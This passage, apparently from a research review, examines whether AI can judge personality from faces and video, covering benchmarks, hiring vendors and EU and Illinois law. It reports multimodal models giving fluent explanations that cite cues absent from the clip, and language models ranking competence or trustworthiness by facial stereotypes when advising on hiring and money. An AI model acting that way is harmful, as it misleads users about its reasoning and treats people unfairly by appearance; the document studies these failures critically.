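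Parts of this critique fit Kachur and colleagues less well. Andrews and colleagues argue that a program trained on labelled data predicts only the judgment of whoever supplied the labels, but here the labels were self-reports from a 75-item questionnaire, a reasonable criterion for personality. Andrews and colleagues also quote the phrase "a potential biological basis" as if it referred to the link between faces and traits. Kachur and colleagues were discussing why the five predicted traits correlate with one another, and they also offered picture quality as an explanation. The central criticism still holds. Kachur and colleagues call their results "solid evidence" that facial cues are associated with all the Big Five, but a network that detected only age and grooming could have produced similar correlations.

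### Tests on new people

A measure of conscientiousness should correlate with measures of other traits in much the same way wherever researchers use it, but the men's photo scores do not. The table compares the correlations between traits in Kachur and colleagues' data with those in the 2025 draft on MBA graduates.

| Pair of traits, men | Questionnaires, 2020 | Photo scores, 2020 | Photo scores, MBA graduates |
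|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −.46 | −.43 | −.06 |
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | .41 | .55 | −.30 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −.12 | −.40 | .64 |
| Extraversion and openness | .25 | −.09 | .74 |

Some change was likely, since American MBA graduates are a select group and Kachur's team had updated the algorithm in between. But in 2020, men the algorithm scored as more conscientious tended to get lower openness scores, while among the graduates they got higher ones. At least one of these two trait scores probably measured something different in the two samples. The correlations among the women's scores were more consistent, with nine of the ten keeping the same sign.

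There are few independent replications of the 2020 result. The closest to one is in slides from February 2025, in which Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) compared photo scores with questionnaires for 544 men and 380 women from leading MBA programmes. The correlations averaged .17 for men and .19 for women, compared with .23 and .25 in the original test, even though the updated algorithm was trained on ten times as many people. At that level, the photo scores would correctly rank two people on a trait 55% or 56% of the time. MBA students differ less in age than the Russian volunteers did, and perhaps less in personality, and either would lower the correlations. The result confirms that the photographs contain some information about how people describe themselves, but on average the photo score for a trait accounts for only about 3% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

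## Video models and multimodal models as judges of personality

Programs that score personality from video can use speech, movement and changes of expression, which a photograph leaves out. Most of them have learned from strangers' impressions, whereas Kachur's photo algorithm learned from people's own questionnaire answers. Impressions are much easier to collect because crowd workers can rate anyone on YouTube without needing the person in the clip to fill in a questionnaire.

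### Two datasets with different targets

In *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, Liao, Song and Gunes (2022) tested the same programs on the two most widely used public datasets, one for each criterion.

ChaLearn First Impressions, a dataset from 2016, has 10,000 clips of 2,764 YouTube users talking to a camera for about 15 seconds each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the Big Five traits of the person in each clip, and the scores run from 0 to 1. The scores measure apparent personality, since nobody asked the YouTubers to describe their own.

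The way ChaLearn is divided may inflate the programs' scores. The 6,000 training clips show 2,624 people, and the 2,000 validation clips, which researchers use to choose between versions of a program, show 1,484. The whole dataset has only 2,764 people, so at least 1,344 of them must appear in both sets. If the 2,000 test clips overlap with the training clips in the same way, a program could do well partly by reproducing the crowd's ratings of people in its training data. Liao and colleagues found that programs predicting impressions relied mainly on expression and behaviour, not on who the person was, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

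The UDIVA dataset, from 2021, has 188 sessions in which two people sit at a table, talk, and play games. The 147 volunteers produced about 90 hours of recordings in English, Spanish and Catalan. Participants over 15 completed a Big Five questionnaire about themselves, and those aged 9 to 15 completed a temperament questionnaire about themselves. Parents answered for younger children, so those scores are not self-reports.

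UDIVA had only 99 people for training and 20 for validation. If no one appears in more than one set, at most 28 people remain for testing. A correlation measured on 28 people has to exceed about .37 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly large one could be due to chance.

### Predicting the crowd and predicting the questionnaire

The benchmark reports accuracy as a concordance correlation, or CCC. An ordinary correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too tightly bunched, but the CCC penalises both:

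CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true scores, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. If the averages and standard deviations match, the CCC equals r. If the averages match and the predictions correlate perfectly with the true scores but vary only half as much, the CCC is .80. A program that gives everyone the same score gets a CCC of zero.

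Liao and colleagues tested 26 systems that used sound, pictures or both. The table shows the two with the highest averages, VAT for apparent personality and HRNet for self-reported personality. Both systems use only pictures.

| Trait | VAT, apparent | VAT, self-reported | HRNet, apparent | HRNet, self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .62 | −.01 | .59 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .00 | .69 | .30 |
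| Extraversion | .68 | .00 | .64 | .00 |
| Agreeableness | .52 | .00 | .52 | .17 |
| Neuroticism | .65 | .00 | .63 | .19 |
| Average | .63 | .00 | .61 | .18 |

The system that best predicted impressions could not usefully predict self-reports. Its average of .63 for impressions means it would put roughly 72% of pairs of clips in the same order as the crowd. For self-reports, HRNet's .18 is the highest of 26 averages from a very small test, so luck has probably inflated it. The median system scored .02. HRNet scored zero on extraversion, which is odd because human strangers judge that trait best, but random error in so small a test could easily explain it.

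The .18 can't be compared directly with the photo algorithm's average correlation of .24, because the CCC is usually lower than the correlation for the same predictions. If a program pulls its predictions towards the average, as it must to make the best guesses, a correlation of .31 gives a CCC of only about .18, and .24 gives about .11. So the benchmark doesn't show that video is worse than photographs for predicting self-reports, and it included too few people to show that video is better.

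Some of the gap between the two targets arises because ChaLearn has far more clips and people than UDIVA. To allow for this, the researchers cut ChaLearn down to UDIVA's size and shortened the UDIVA clips to 15 seconds. Performance fell, but the six programs they tested still predicted impressions better than self-reports.

A simpler reason for the gap is that a clip contains everything the crowd worker saw of the person. If she rated someone as anxious because of a frown, that frown is also in the video the program analyzes. People filling in a questionnaire about themselves draw on years of private experience, little of which may show while they build a Lego model. The researchers measured 17 facial movements, such as raising the brows, and found that these were much more weakly linked to self-reports than to impressions.

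The programs predicted self-reports best from recordings of a competitive card game. That fits Funder's point that people have to do something relevant to a trait before anyone can judge it, though the test is too small to say so with confidence. Adding the other activities did not clearly help.

### How a useless program scores 88%

Papers that use ChaLearn usually report "accuracy", which is one minus the average size of the error. It can be mistaken for the percentage of correct answers. If a program predicts .60 and the crowd's score is .50, the error is .10 and the accuracy for that clip is 90%.

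One system in the benchmark, a network that uses six face images from each clip, had a CCC of zero for every trait. Its accuracy was 88.1%, compared with about 91% for the best systems.

The useless network scores so well because the crowd's ratings bunch around the middle of the scale. Predicting something near the average for everyone misses by only about .12. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about .15, from which one can calculate the accuracy that any correlation would produce. The table's figures hold only if programs pull their predictions towards the average by the right amount.

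| Correlation with the crowd's scores | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% |
| .24 | 88.5% |
| .68 | 91.3% |
| .95 | 96.3% |

A program with a correlation of .24 would beat one that gives everybody the average score by less than half a percentage point. Real progress also looks small on this measure, since going from 88% to 91% means cutting the average error by about a quarter. Readers need the score of the program that always gives the average to interpret such a figure, but few outside the field would think to ask for it.

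For self-reports on UDIVA, the system with the smallest average squared error (VAT, at 0.96) also had a CCC of zero, apparently because it gave almost everyone the same score. HRNet had the highest CCC but one of the larger errors (1.28). For an assistant that acts on one user's score, HRNet's larger errors matter at least as much as its slight ability to tell people apart.

Published figures can be too high for other reasons. The six-image network had a reported accuracy of 91.2%, but Liao and colleagues got 88.1% using the original settings. Four of the seven systems they rebuilt fell short of their published results. The programs also predicted impressions clearly less well when the researchers divided the ChaLearn clips in ten other ways, so the official test clips may happen to be easy.

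### Newer attempts to predict self-reports

Kong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalised Human Internal Cognition from External Expressive Behaviours*, argue that earlier programs predict self-reported personality poorly because they work like outside observers. Their method first trains a network to produce plausible facial reactions to another person's speech and expressions. It then uses a short recording of the user to adjust the network's weights so that the network reacts as that user would. A second network predicts the Big Five scores from the adjusted weights. Kong and colleagues call these weights a simulation of the person's cognition, and report the best results so far for what they call real personality.

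The name overstates what the method can do. The adjustments come entirely from the recording, so they can't add information about the user. They might make faint information easier to use, as a good summary does, but if a worrier behaves like everyone else for those few seconds, the simulation of that person will also behave like everyone else.

Other researchers have changed what the program predicts instead of the program itself. *Enhancing Personality Recognition by Comparing the Predictive Power of Traits* (2026) breaks each trait into facets and then into 12 questionnaire items, predicts these parts, and combines the predictions into a trait score. This is sensible, because "worries a lot" may show on video when neuroticism as a whole doesn't. But the data come from a release of UDIVA with 134 people, and a new best result on this dataset will be hard to distinguish from luck until someone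 records many more people who have also filled in questionnaires.

### Multimodal models and their reasons

The programs in the benchmark only score personality. Multimodal models, which take images, video or sound as well as text, can do this without special training and can also give reasons for their scores. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on a new benchmark, MM-OCEAN, to see whether those reasons are sound.

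It uses 1,104 of the ChaLearn clips. For each clip, a model does three things:

- It rates the person on each Big Five trait, from "very low" to "very high" in five steps.
- It explains the ratings, and another AI model marks the explanation out of 10.
- It answers multiple-choice questions about what happened in the clip, for instance when the person's expression changed or which trait a gesture supports.

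The researchers count a model's ratings for a clip as correct if it gets at least three of the five traits right, and its cues as correct if it gets at least half of the questions right. On average across the models, 51% of the clips with correct ratings had the wrong cues. The share of all clips on which a model had correct ratings, correct cues and an explanation marked at least 7 ranged from 0 to 33.5%. The table shows a selection of the results.

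| Model | Trait ratings correct | Cue questions correct | Wrong cues, when ratings were correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 66.5% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 66.4% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 49.7% | 40.7% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 48.1% | 41.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 31.9% | 69.7% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 36.0% | 16.7% | 82.3% | 0.0% |

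The first column contains another version of the accuracy trap. The researchers compare the models with random guessing, which would get 20% of ratings right, but 47.5% of the correct answers are "medium". A program that always answered "medium", without using the video, would therefore beat eight of the 27 models and score within about two points of the average for all 27. A model that is right half the time would beat that program by only 2.5 points. Some of the eight models may still partly predict how the crowd ranks people, because exact matches are a crude test of that.

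The multimodal models did worst on neuroticism, with 37.7% of ratings correct compared with 54.5% for extraversion. Kang and colleagues suggest that inner emotional states are hard for models to infer from such short clips. This doesn't explain the result well, because the correct answer is the crowd's impression, which was also based only on the clip. VAT, which was trained on the crowd's scores, predicted neuroticism about as well as the other traits. The multimodal models missed by an average of 0.87 steps on neuroticism, while always answering "medium" would miss by an average of about 0.57 across all five traits. Errors that large suggest that the models and the crowd use the neuroticism scale differently, perhaps with different midpoints or even with the ends reversed.

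In every case, a model's rating counts as correct if it matches Mechanical Turk workers' impressions of a stranger, and nobody knows whether the stranger would agree with those impressions.

The "right cues" are tied even less directly to the person's actual personality. An AI model first listed what happened in each clip, and human annotators checked the list. A second model was given the crowd's score for each trait and wrote an analysis citing items from the list as evidence. A third wrote most of the questions from those analyses, and experts reviewed them. In one example, a man leans in, widens his eyes and raises his brows, and the answer key counts this as evidence of high agreeableness. The benchmark tests only whether a model identifies the behaviour that another model picked to justify the crowd's score, not whether that behaviour correlates with the trait or whether judges rely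 on it.

Some of the questions also have little to do with personality. Models did worst on questions that give coordinates in the frame and ask what is happening there (30.7% correct), and much better on those about chains of cause and effect (64.8%). Kang and colleagues accept that the high rate of wrong cues may partly reflect how they designed the questions.

Still, the benchmark shows that a model's fluent explanation of its scores is poor evidence that it saw what it describes. Newer models are much better at finding the cues, and GPT-5.5 answered twice as many questions about them correctly as GPT-4o. But the two models' ratings matched the crowd's almost equally often, at 56% and 53%.

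### Language models that judge character from faces

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested whether general-purpose models share people's stereotypes about faces. In 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, they showed four models pairs of faces and asked which person was, for example, more competent or trustworthy.

Most of the faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and then strengthened or weakened those features. The faces in a pair differed by two, four or six standard deviations. Because these people don't exist, neither face can be the right answer, and a model with no stereotypes should refuse to choose or pick each face about equally often.

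The table shows how often each model chose the face designed to look more competent. The last column gives the results when the model was advising on whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund, or who should manage a retirement portfolio.

| Model | Competence, small difference | Competence, large difference | Competence, all pairs | Hiring and money decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
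| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.0% | 100% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 87.0% | 100% | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 89.4% |

A face is no basis for choosing a fund manager, but all three newer models followed the faces more often than GPT-4o did when giving advice, even though they can reason step by step before answering.

GPT-4o also chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time when the researchers asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or the operator of a Ponzi scheme. They had dropped any questions that the model refused to answer. When asked which rhesus macaque looked more trustworthy in photographs, the model chose the one that people had rated as nicer in 66% of trials. Its training data is unlikely to have included character ratings of those monkeys, so it had probably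 learned something general about which features look trustworthy.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models may exaggerate the human bias. They estimate from earlier ratings that people would choose the more competent-looking face in about 63% of the same trials, whereas GPT-4o chose it in 88%. They also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on a nine-point scale. The designed differences explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4% in people's.

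The second comparison is less alarming than it sounds because the human ratings came from many people with their own tastes in faces, while GPT-4o's came from one model asked the same question 50 times. A single person asked 50 times might also give fairly consistent answers. The researchers say the difference could partly reflect how uniform the answers are.

Uniform answers can also do harm, however. If a hundred employers each judge for themselves who looks competent, an applicant who makes a bad impression on one can try the next. If they all use the same model, it will probably give the same face a low rating every time.

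The study measures how closely the models agree with human impressions, so it doesn't directly show how accurately they would judge real people. It didn't test the Big Five as such, though GPT-4o also chose the expected faces more often than chance for related words such as "hardworking", "lazy", "warm" and "selfish". Lehr and colleagues told the models to go with their instincts if unsure. A system without that instruction might refuse more often, and the researchers call for tests under more realistic conditions.

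### How a model picks up an impression

A model can learn to associate certain faces with trustworthiness without being explicitly taught to. CLIP, a widely used type of vision-language model, learns by matching pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Training adjusts its weights so that the list of numbers it produces for a picture is more similar to the list for that picture's caption than to the lists for other captions. If people tend to write "friendly" near pictures of smiling faces and "tough" near pictures of heavy brows, CLIP will link those words with those features even if the captions are false, because its training score depends only on how well it matches pictures with their captions.

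*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compares several CLIP models' impressions of faces with people's. The match was closest for visible qualities that a society largely agrees on, such as gender, age and happiness. For most attributes, the models trained on the largest dataset, with about two billion pictures, matched people best. Training on more data of this kind seems to make a model reproduce people's impressions of a face more precisely, but it provides no way to check whether those impressions are right.

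Lehr and colleagues think the models they tested most likely learned the bias from language alone, since people's looks influence the words others use to describe them. They consider it less likely that the models were trained on faces with trait labels. The CLIP results suggest a third possibility, that models learn to link faces with traits from ordinary image captions. Companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell which of these matters most.

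*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) tested which features models respond to. The researchers generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as hair, glasses, a tattoo or clothes. Six models then chose one word from pairs such as "stable" or "anxious" and "wealthy" or "poor". The researchers asked each question 12 times, three times in each of four orderings.

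About 15 of 34 features accounted for nearly 80% of the changes in the models' answers, compared with 44% if all 34 had been equally influential. The researchers had already narrowed the list to features whose changes were easy to see. Clothing style had the largest effect, and worn or distressed clothes shifted judgments more than smart ones. Skin blemishes and hair colour had almost no effect. The effect of clothes may be somewhat overstated, because the pictures used to test them showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders.

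When the same person changed appearance, the models' judgments of wealth and style changed most, while their judgments of personality were comparatively stable. This is mildly reassuring for the video assistant, since it may rate a user in an old jumper as poorer without rating them as much more anxious. But the models also gave less favourable answers for people who looked old or obese, and age and weight are harder to change than clothes.

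### A robot's first impression

Most developers would like to predict a user's actual personality but use impressions because those are the labels they have. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, instead set out to predict apparent personality. They imagine a robot that meets someone for the first time and, before hearing anything, forms an impression from the face and uses it to choose how to start the conversation.

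GlanceFace, a system by Chen and colleagues, predicts types from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead of Big Five scores. The MBTI sorts people into 16 types by four either/or choices, such as introverted or extraverted. Chen and colleagues chose it because it is popular and its types are easy for language models to interpret. None of the four choices corresponds to neuroticism, so GlanceFace would not help identify a worried user.

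The labels come from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on the personality types of well-known people. The researchers matched these votes with photographs of 3,092 people for training and 216 for testing. Voters presumably judge by interviews, films and gossip as well as looks, so the votes reflect public reputation rather than first impressions from faces or self-reports.

GlanceFace combines a face-recognition network with a vision-language model's description of the picture, which may reflect impressions that model learned from captions. In training, GlanceFace gives more weight to people on whom voters agreed. With equal numbers of votes, someone with a 95-to-5 split counts about three times as much as someone with an 80-to-20 split, and any split closer than 75 to 25 is ignored. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what voters think.

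| Measure | One photograph | All photographs of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Exact type, out of 16 | 18.8% | 26.4% |
| Best rival system, exact type | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Introvert and extravert put in the right order | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The lead over the best rival in the last column is nine people out of 216. The one-photograph column is more relevant to a robot, because the test set has about 184 photographs per person, presumably from many occasions, while a robot that has just met someone has only what its camera sees at that moment. From one photograph, GlanceFace would put an introvert and an extravert in the same order as the voters did about six times in ten.

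Chen and colleagues say their predictions "reflect perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality". They advise against using them for high-stakes decisions and call for consent, fairness checks and human oversight. They did not test whether a robot that adapts in this way starts conversations better.

Apparent personality is the right target for some products. For example, someone rehearsing a video greeting may want to know whether strangers will find it cold, so the model should predict the strangers' opinion. But a robot choosing how to greet a visitor needs to know what the visitor would like, and GlanceFace only predicts how fans might vote on the visitor's personality if the visitor were famous.

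## Systems sold to employers, and the law on reading personality from faces

Hiring is the best-documented use of personality scores from video. In an automated video interview, an applicant records answers to set questions, and software scores the recording, often on the Big Five. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) report in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* that one vendor had run more than a million such interviews by mid-2019. At that time, researchers had published very little on whether the scores were reliable or valid.

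### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

The company HireVue used to score job applicants partly on their facial expressions. In 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), complained about this to the US Federal Trade Commission, arguing that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. It had made the change in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. HireVue said it stopped because software had become better at analysing language and its internal research showed that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments". It also said that the technology "wasn't worth the concern".

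The first reason is a claim about incremental validity, that analyzing an applicant's face added little to what HireVue learned from the applicant's words. The research was the company's own, and a firm facing a complaint may well prefer a technical explanation. But HireVue had been selling facial analysis, so it had no obvious motive to understate its value.

HireVue still used other nonverbal signals, such as intonation, after the announcement, according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). HireVue also published the result of an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined only one assessment, for people early in their careers. A fair assessment can also be inaccurate, since software that scored applicants at random would treat every group alike.

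### What a bookshelf does to a personality score

Other vendors continued to score video. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, name Retorio and myInterview as the companies that took HireVue's place. Retorio, a spin-off of the Technical University of Munich, has advertised that its software "reliably detects" important personality traits even from short application videos.

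Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk (Bavarian Broadcasting) tested that software in 2021 with several hundred clips, changing one thing at a time. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes two versions of the test. In one, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and manner. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. The table gives the main results as described in Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable to AI*.

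| Change to the video | Change in the scores |
|---|---|
| The actress put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| The actress put on a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| A bookshelf or a picture appeared behind an Asian applicant | Much more conscientious, clearly less neurotic |
| The producers darkened a Black woman's video | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| The producers altered the sound | Little change |

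Bayerischer Rundfunk calls some of the differences considerable, but neither account gives them in points, and their size matters. For example, if a bookshelf raised an average applicant's conscientiousness score by half a standard deviation, the applicant would score higher than 69% of the others. With a shift a tenth as large, that figure would be only 52%.

The digital changes are the stronger evidence. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so part of the difference in score between two of her clips could come from how she spoke or moved. When producers add a bookshelf to an existing recording, the person's behaviour is identical in both versions, so any change in the score must come from the background.

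Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is probably true, and a program trained on human impressions should reproduce their influence. A bookshelf will stop being evidence of personality once applicants learn that it helps, because they can add one with video-call software. Until then, it is arguably a valid cue, since people who keep their books in order may be more conscientious. The company's co-founder told MIT Technology Review that Retorio is an assisting tool used alongside people and "not an automatic filter" (*We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*). Using it that way limits the harm of a wrong score but doesn't make the score more accurate.

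The same journalists tried MyInterview, which also scores the Big Five. Their test applicant answered every question by reading a Wikipedia entry on psychometrics aloud in German. The software transcribed this as nonsense English, produced a personality profile, and rated her a 73% match for the office job. A psychologist working with the company said it had taken her traits from her voice. If so, the words didn't affect her profile, but the software still gave no warning that the interview had gone wrong.

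Anyone can try a milder version of these tests with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a program that scores the Big Five from a face. Users can watch their scores change as they adjust the lighting or put on glasses. The program is a teaching tool, so its results are not evidence about any particular commercial product.

### How well automated interviews measure personality

Tests like these can show that a score changes when it shouldn't, but not how closely it matches anyone's personality. Hickman and colleagues built their own systems to measure that match. They collected mock interviews from 324 online workers and two groups of students (432 and 317 people), asking each group different questions. Software measured the interviewees' words, the sound of their voices, head position and 19 facial muscle movements.

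For each group and each trait, the researchers trained one program to predict self-reports and another to predict ratings from research assistants or doctoral students. The researchers call these ratings "interviewer-reports", though the raters only watched the recordings.

The programs trained on self-reports barely worked. Their predictions correlated with self-reports at about .12 for new people from the same group and .07 for people from the other groups. A few hundred people may be too few to learn such a weak signal from; Kachur's team had more than 12,000 volunteers. The programs trained on ratings did much better, with correlations of .40 within a group and .37 in the others. They transferred well to new people and new questions, but they had learned to predict raters' impressions.

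To test reliability, the researchers had another 99 students do the same interview twice, usually about a week and a half apart. The first two columns of figures in the table show the correlation between one program's scores for the two interviews. The third shows the correlation when one program scored the first interview and a program trained on a different group scored the second. The last column shows how much of the weight in the programs trained on ratings went to words.

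| Trait | Same program, trained on self-reports | Same program, trained on ratings | Two programs, trained on ratings | Weight on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .34 | .70 | .66 | 34% |
| Conscientiousness | .30 | .65 | .53 | 54% |
| Openness | .32 | .52 | .31 | 87% |
| Agreeableness | .56 | .43 | .19 | 87% |
| Emotional stability | .76 | .23 | .05 | 80% |

Programs trained on ratings gave the same student quite different emotional stability scores within two weeks, while scores from a good questionnaire correlate at .83 over six years. Programs trained on self-reports were much more consistent, at .76, but their scores correlated with self-reports in new groups at only .10, so they were reliably measuring something that was hardly emotional stability. One candidate is the speaker's sex, which a program can detect from the pitch of a voice. Pitch barely changes in two weeks,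 and women report somewhat more neuroticism on average.

Words received most of the weight for every trait except extraversion. The face and head received 28% of the weight for extraversion and 9% for conscientiousness. For emotional stability, the face, head and voice together received 20%. These shares are a rough guide, because the weight on words in the extraversion programs varied between groups from 17.5% to 60% with little effect on accuracy. Removing the facial measurements and seeing how much accuracy falls would be a firmer test, and HireVue says it did roughly this.

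A program trained on these ratings is limited by how well they match self-reports. The ratings correlated with self-reports at .33 for extraversion, .20 for emotional stability and .09 for conscientiousness. If the program's scores are related to self-reports only through what the raters noticed, their correlation with self-reports would be about .64 × .33 = .21 for extraversion, enough to order 57% of pairs of people correctly. For emotional stability, it would be at most about .27 × .20 = .05, or 52% of pairs.

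Besides impressions, the scores predicted some academic results. In the larger student group, adding them to the self-reports and ratings explained another 2 to 3 percentage points of the variation in high-school grades and another 6 to 7 points of the variation in maths test scores. The gains in the other group were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of this may come from verbal ability. The conscientiousness programs gave higher scores to people who talked more and used longer words. The programs' scores correlated with verbal test results at .10 to .19, while self-reported conscientiousness was almost unrelated to those results (−.01 and .06). Human ratings also correlated with the verbal tests (.17 and .19), so the raters may have mistaken fluency for conscientiousness and passed the error on to the programs. The study had no data on job performance, so it could not test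 whether the scores predict good work, which may matter more to an employer than what they measure. Hickman and colleagues consider such data necessary before anyone uses the scores to select staff.

In later validation work, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* examines job competency scores from models designed to work across roles and employers. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* evaluates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Neither paper validates another vendor's personality scores, because evidence for one behaviour-based measure doesn't carry over to another.

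### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to what they do and where companies use them. Two of its definitions come close to covering personality, but neither clearly does.

Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Neuroticism is a trait, not an emotion or an intention, so the definition probably excludes a program that scores it directly from a face. If a program first detects fear or sadness and then converts that into a neuroticism score, the definition probably covers at least the first step.

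Biometric categorisation fits better. It means assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, and recital 16, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "behavioural or personality traits" among its examples. The Act makes an exception for features that are ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A personality-scoring feature would be unlikely to qualify, because an assistant can do tasks such as explaining a tax form without it.

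A score on a continuous scale may not count as a "category", though a label such as "high in neuroticism" almost certainly would. It is also unsettled whether biometric data must be able to identify someone. The Act's definition leaves out this GDPR condition, but under another recital the term is to be interpreted in the light of the GDPR.

The table applies these definitions to personality scores read from a face.

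| Rule in the AI Act | Does it cover personality scores? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Only if the system also infers emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on biometric categorisation to infer race, political or religious beliefs, union membership or sexuality | No, unless the system infers one of these too | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Probably, as biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
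| High-risk duties for recruitment and managing workers | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes | Unsettled | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later of the two new dates, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into regulated products.

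The ban on inferring emotions has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, extend the ban to job applicants. A vendor that scores an applicant's neuroticism from signs of fear therefore takes a legal risk that a vendor analysing only a transcript avoids.

Two other bans mention personality directly. One prohibits companies and authorities from using predicted personality characteristics to score people over time if the scoring leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The other prohibits anyone from using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Neither ban would normally affect an assistant that changes its tone.

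So the same score can be high-risk in a job interview and lightly regulated in a tax assistant. If the assistant's makers gave its scores to the user's employer to help allocate tasks, the assistant would become high-risk. Most breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Challenges facing employers when using AI applications*. For banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

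Meeting these duties would not show that a score is valid. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. But a provider could report how closely its program matches raters' impressions, and even a useless program scores 88% on the measure common in video research.

### Data protection in the EU

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies alongside the AI Act. Using software to evaluate someone's personality from personal data is profiling under Article 4 of the GDPR. A company that does this needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what it is doing with their data.

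Article 9 sets stricter conditions for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. These conditions probably don't apply to an assistant that scores a face without identifying the person. It is less clear whether they apply to a system like Kachur's, which starts from numbers designed to tell one person from another, even if nobody uses them for that. Article 9 also covers health data, and it is unsettled whether a high neuroticism score reveals enough about someone's mental health to count as health data.

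Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant would normally qualify, but explaining a form more slowly would not. The law firm Simmons & Simmons advises employers that a human must always make the final decision. Having someone simply approve the software's result may not be enough, however. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning may apply to an employer who rejects nearly everyone with a low personality score, even if the vendor calls its software an assisting tool.

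The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which makes the validity of personality judgments relevant to the law. How this requirement applies to an estimate is unsettled. If an assistant records that a calm user is "probably more anxious than average", the user can say the record is wrong, and the company can answer that it only stated a probability.

### Illinois

Illinois has a law specifically about these interviews, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect on 1 January 2020. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, employers must explain to applicants how the AI works and what types of characteristics it uses, and must get their consent. The Act covers only hiring for jobs based in Illinois, so it would not apply to the tax assistant.

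Illinois's older Biometric Information Privacy Act could apply. It requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and job applicants have brought a class action against HireVue under this law.

Courts have not settled whether Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers face measurements that nobody uses to identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify a person, but other courts have read it more broadly. A company that measures faces only to score personality therefore can't be sure that it is exempt.

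Both Illinois laws mainly require notice and consent. An employer could comply by telling applicants that software will judge their conscientiousness from video and getting their written agreement, even if the score were unrelated to how conscientious they are.

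## What happens when a conversational system acts on the estimate

Some researchers intend their personality-recognition software for live conversation. *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual based on multi-scale feature* (2025), for example, suggests that interactive systems could identify a user's personality and emotional state in real time and personalise the service. Several steps separate the camera from the personalised service, and a weak score can become even less useful at each one.

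### From the camera to the reply and back

Suppose the video assistant for the tax form picks frames from the call and finds the user's face in them. A trained network gives each frame a neuroticism score, and the system averages the scores. If the average falls in the top fifth for all users, the system adds a line to the language model's prompt: "The user is high in neuroticism. Be reassuring." The language model writes a more soothing reply, the user reacts to it on camera, and that reaction goes into the next score.

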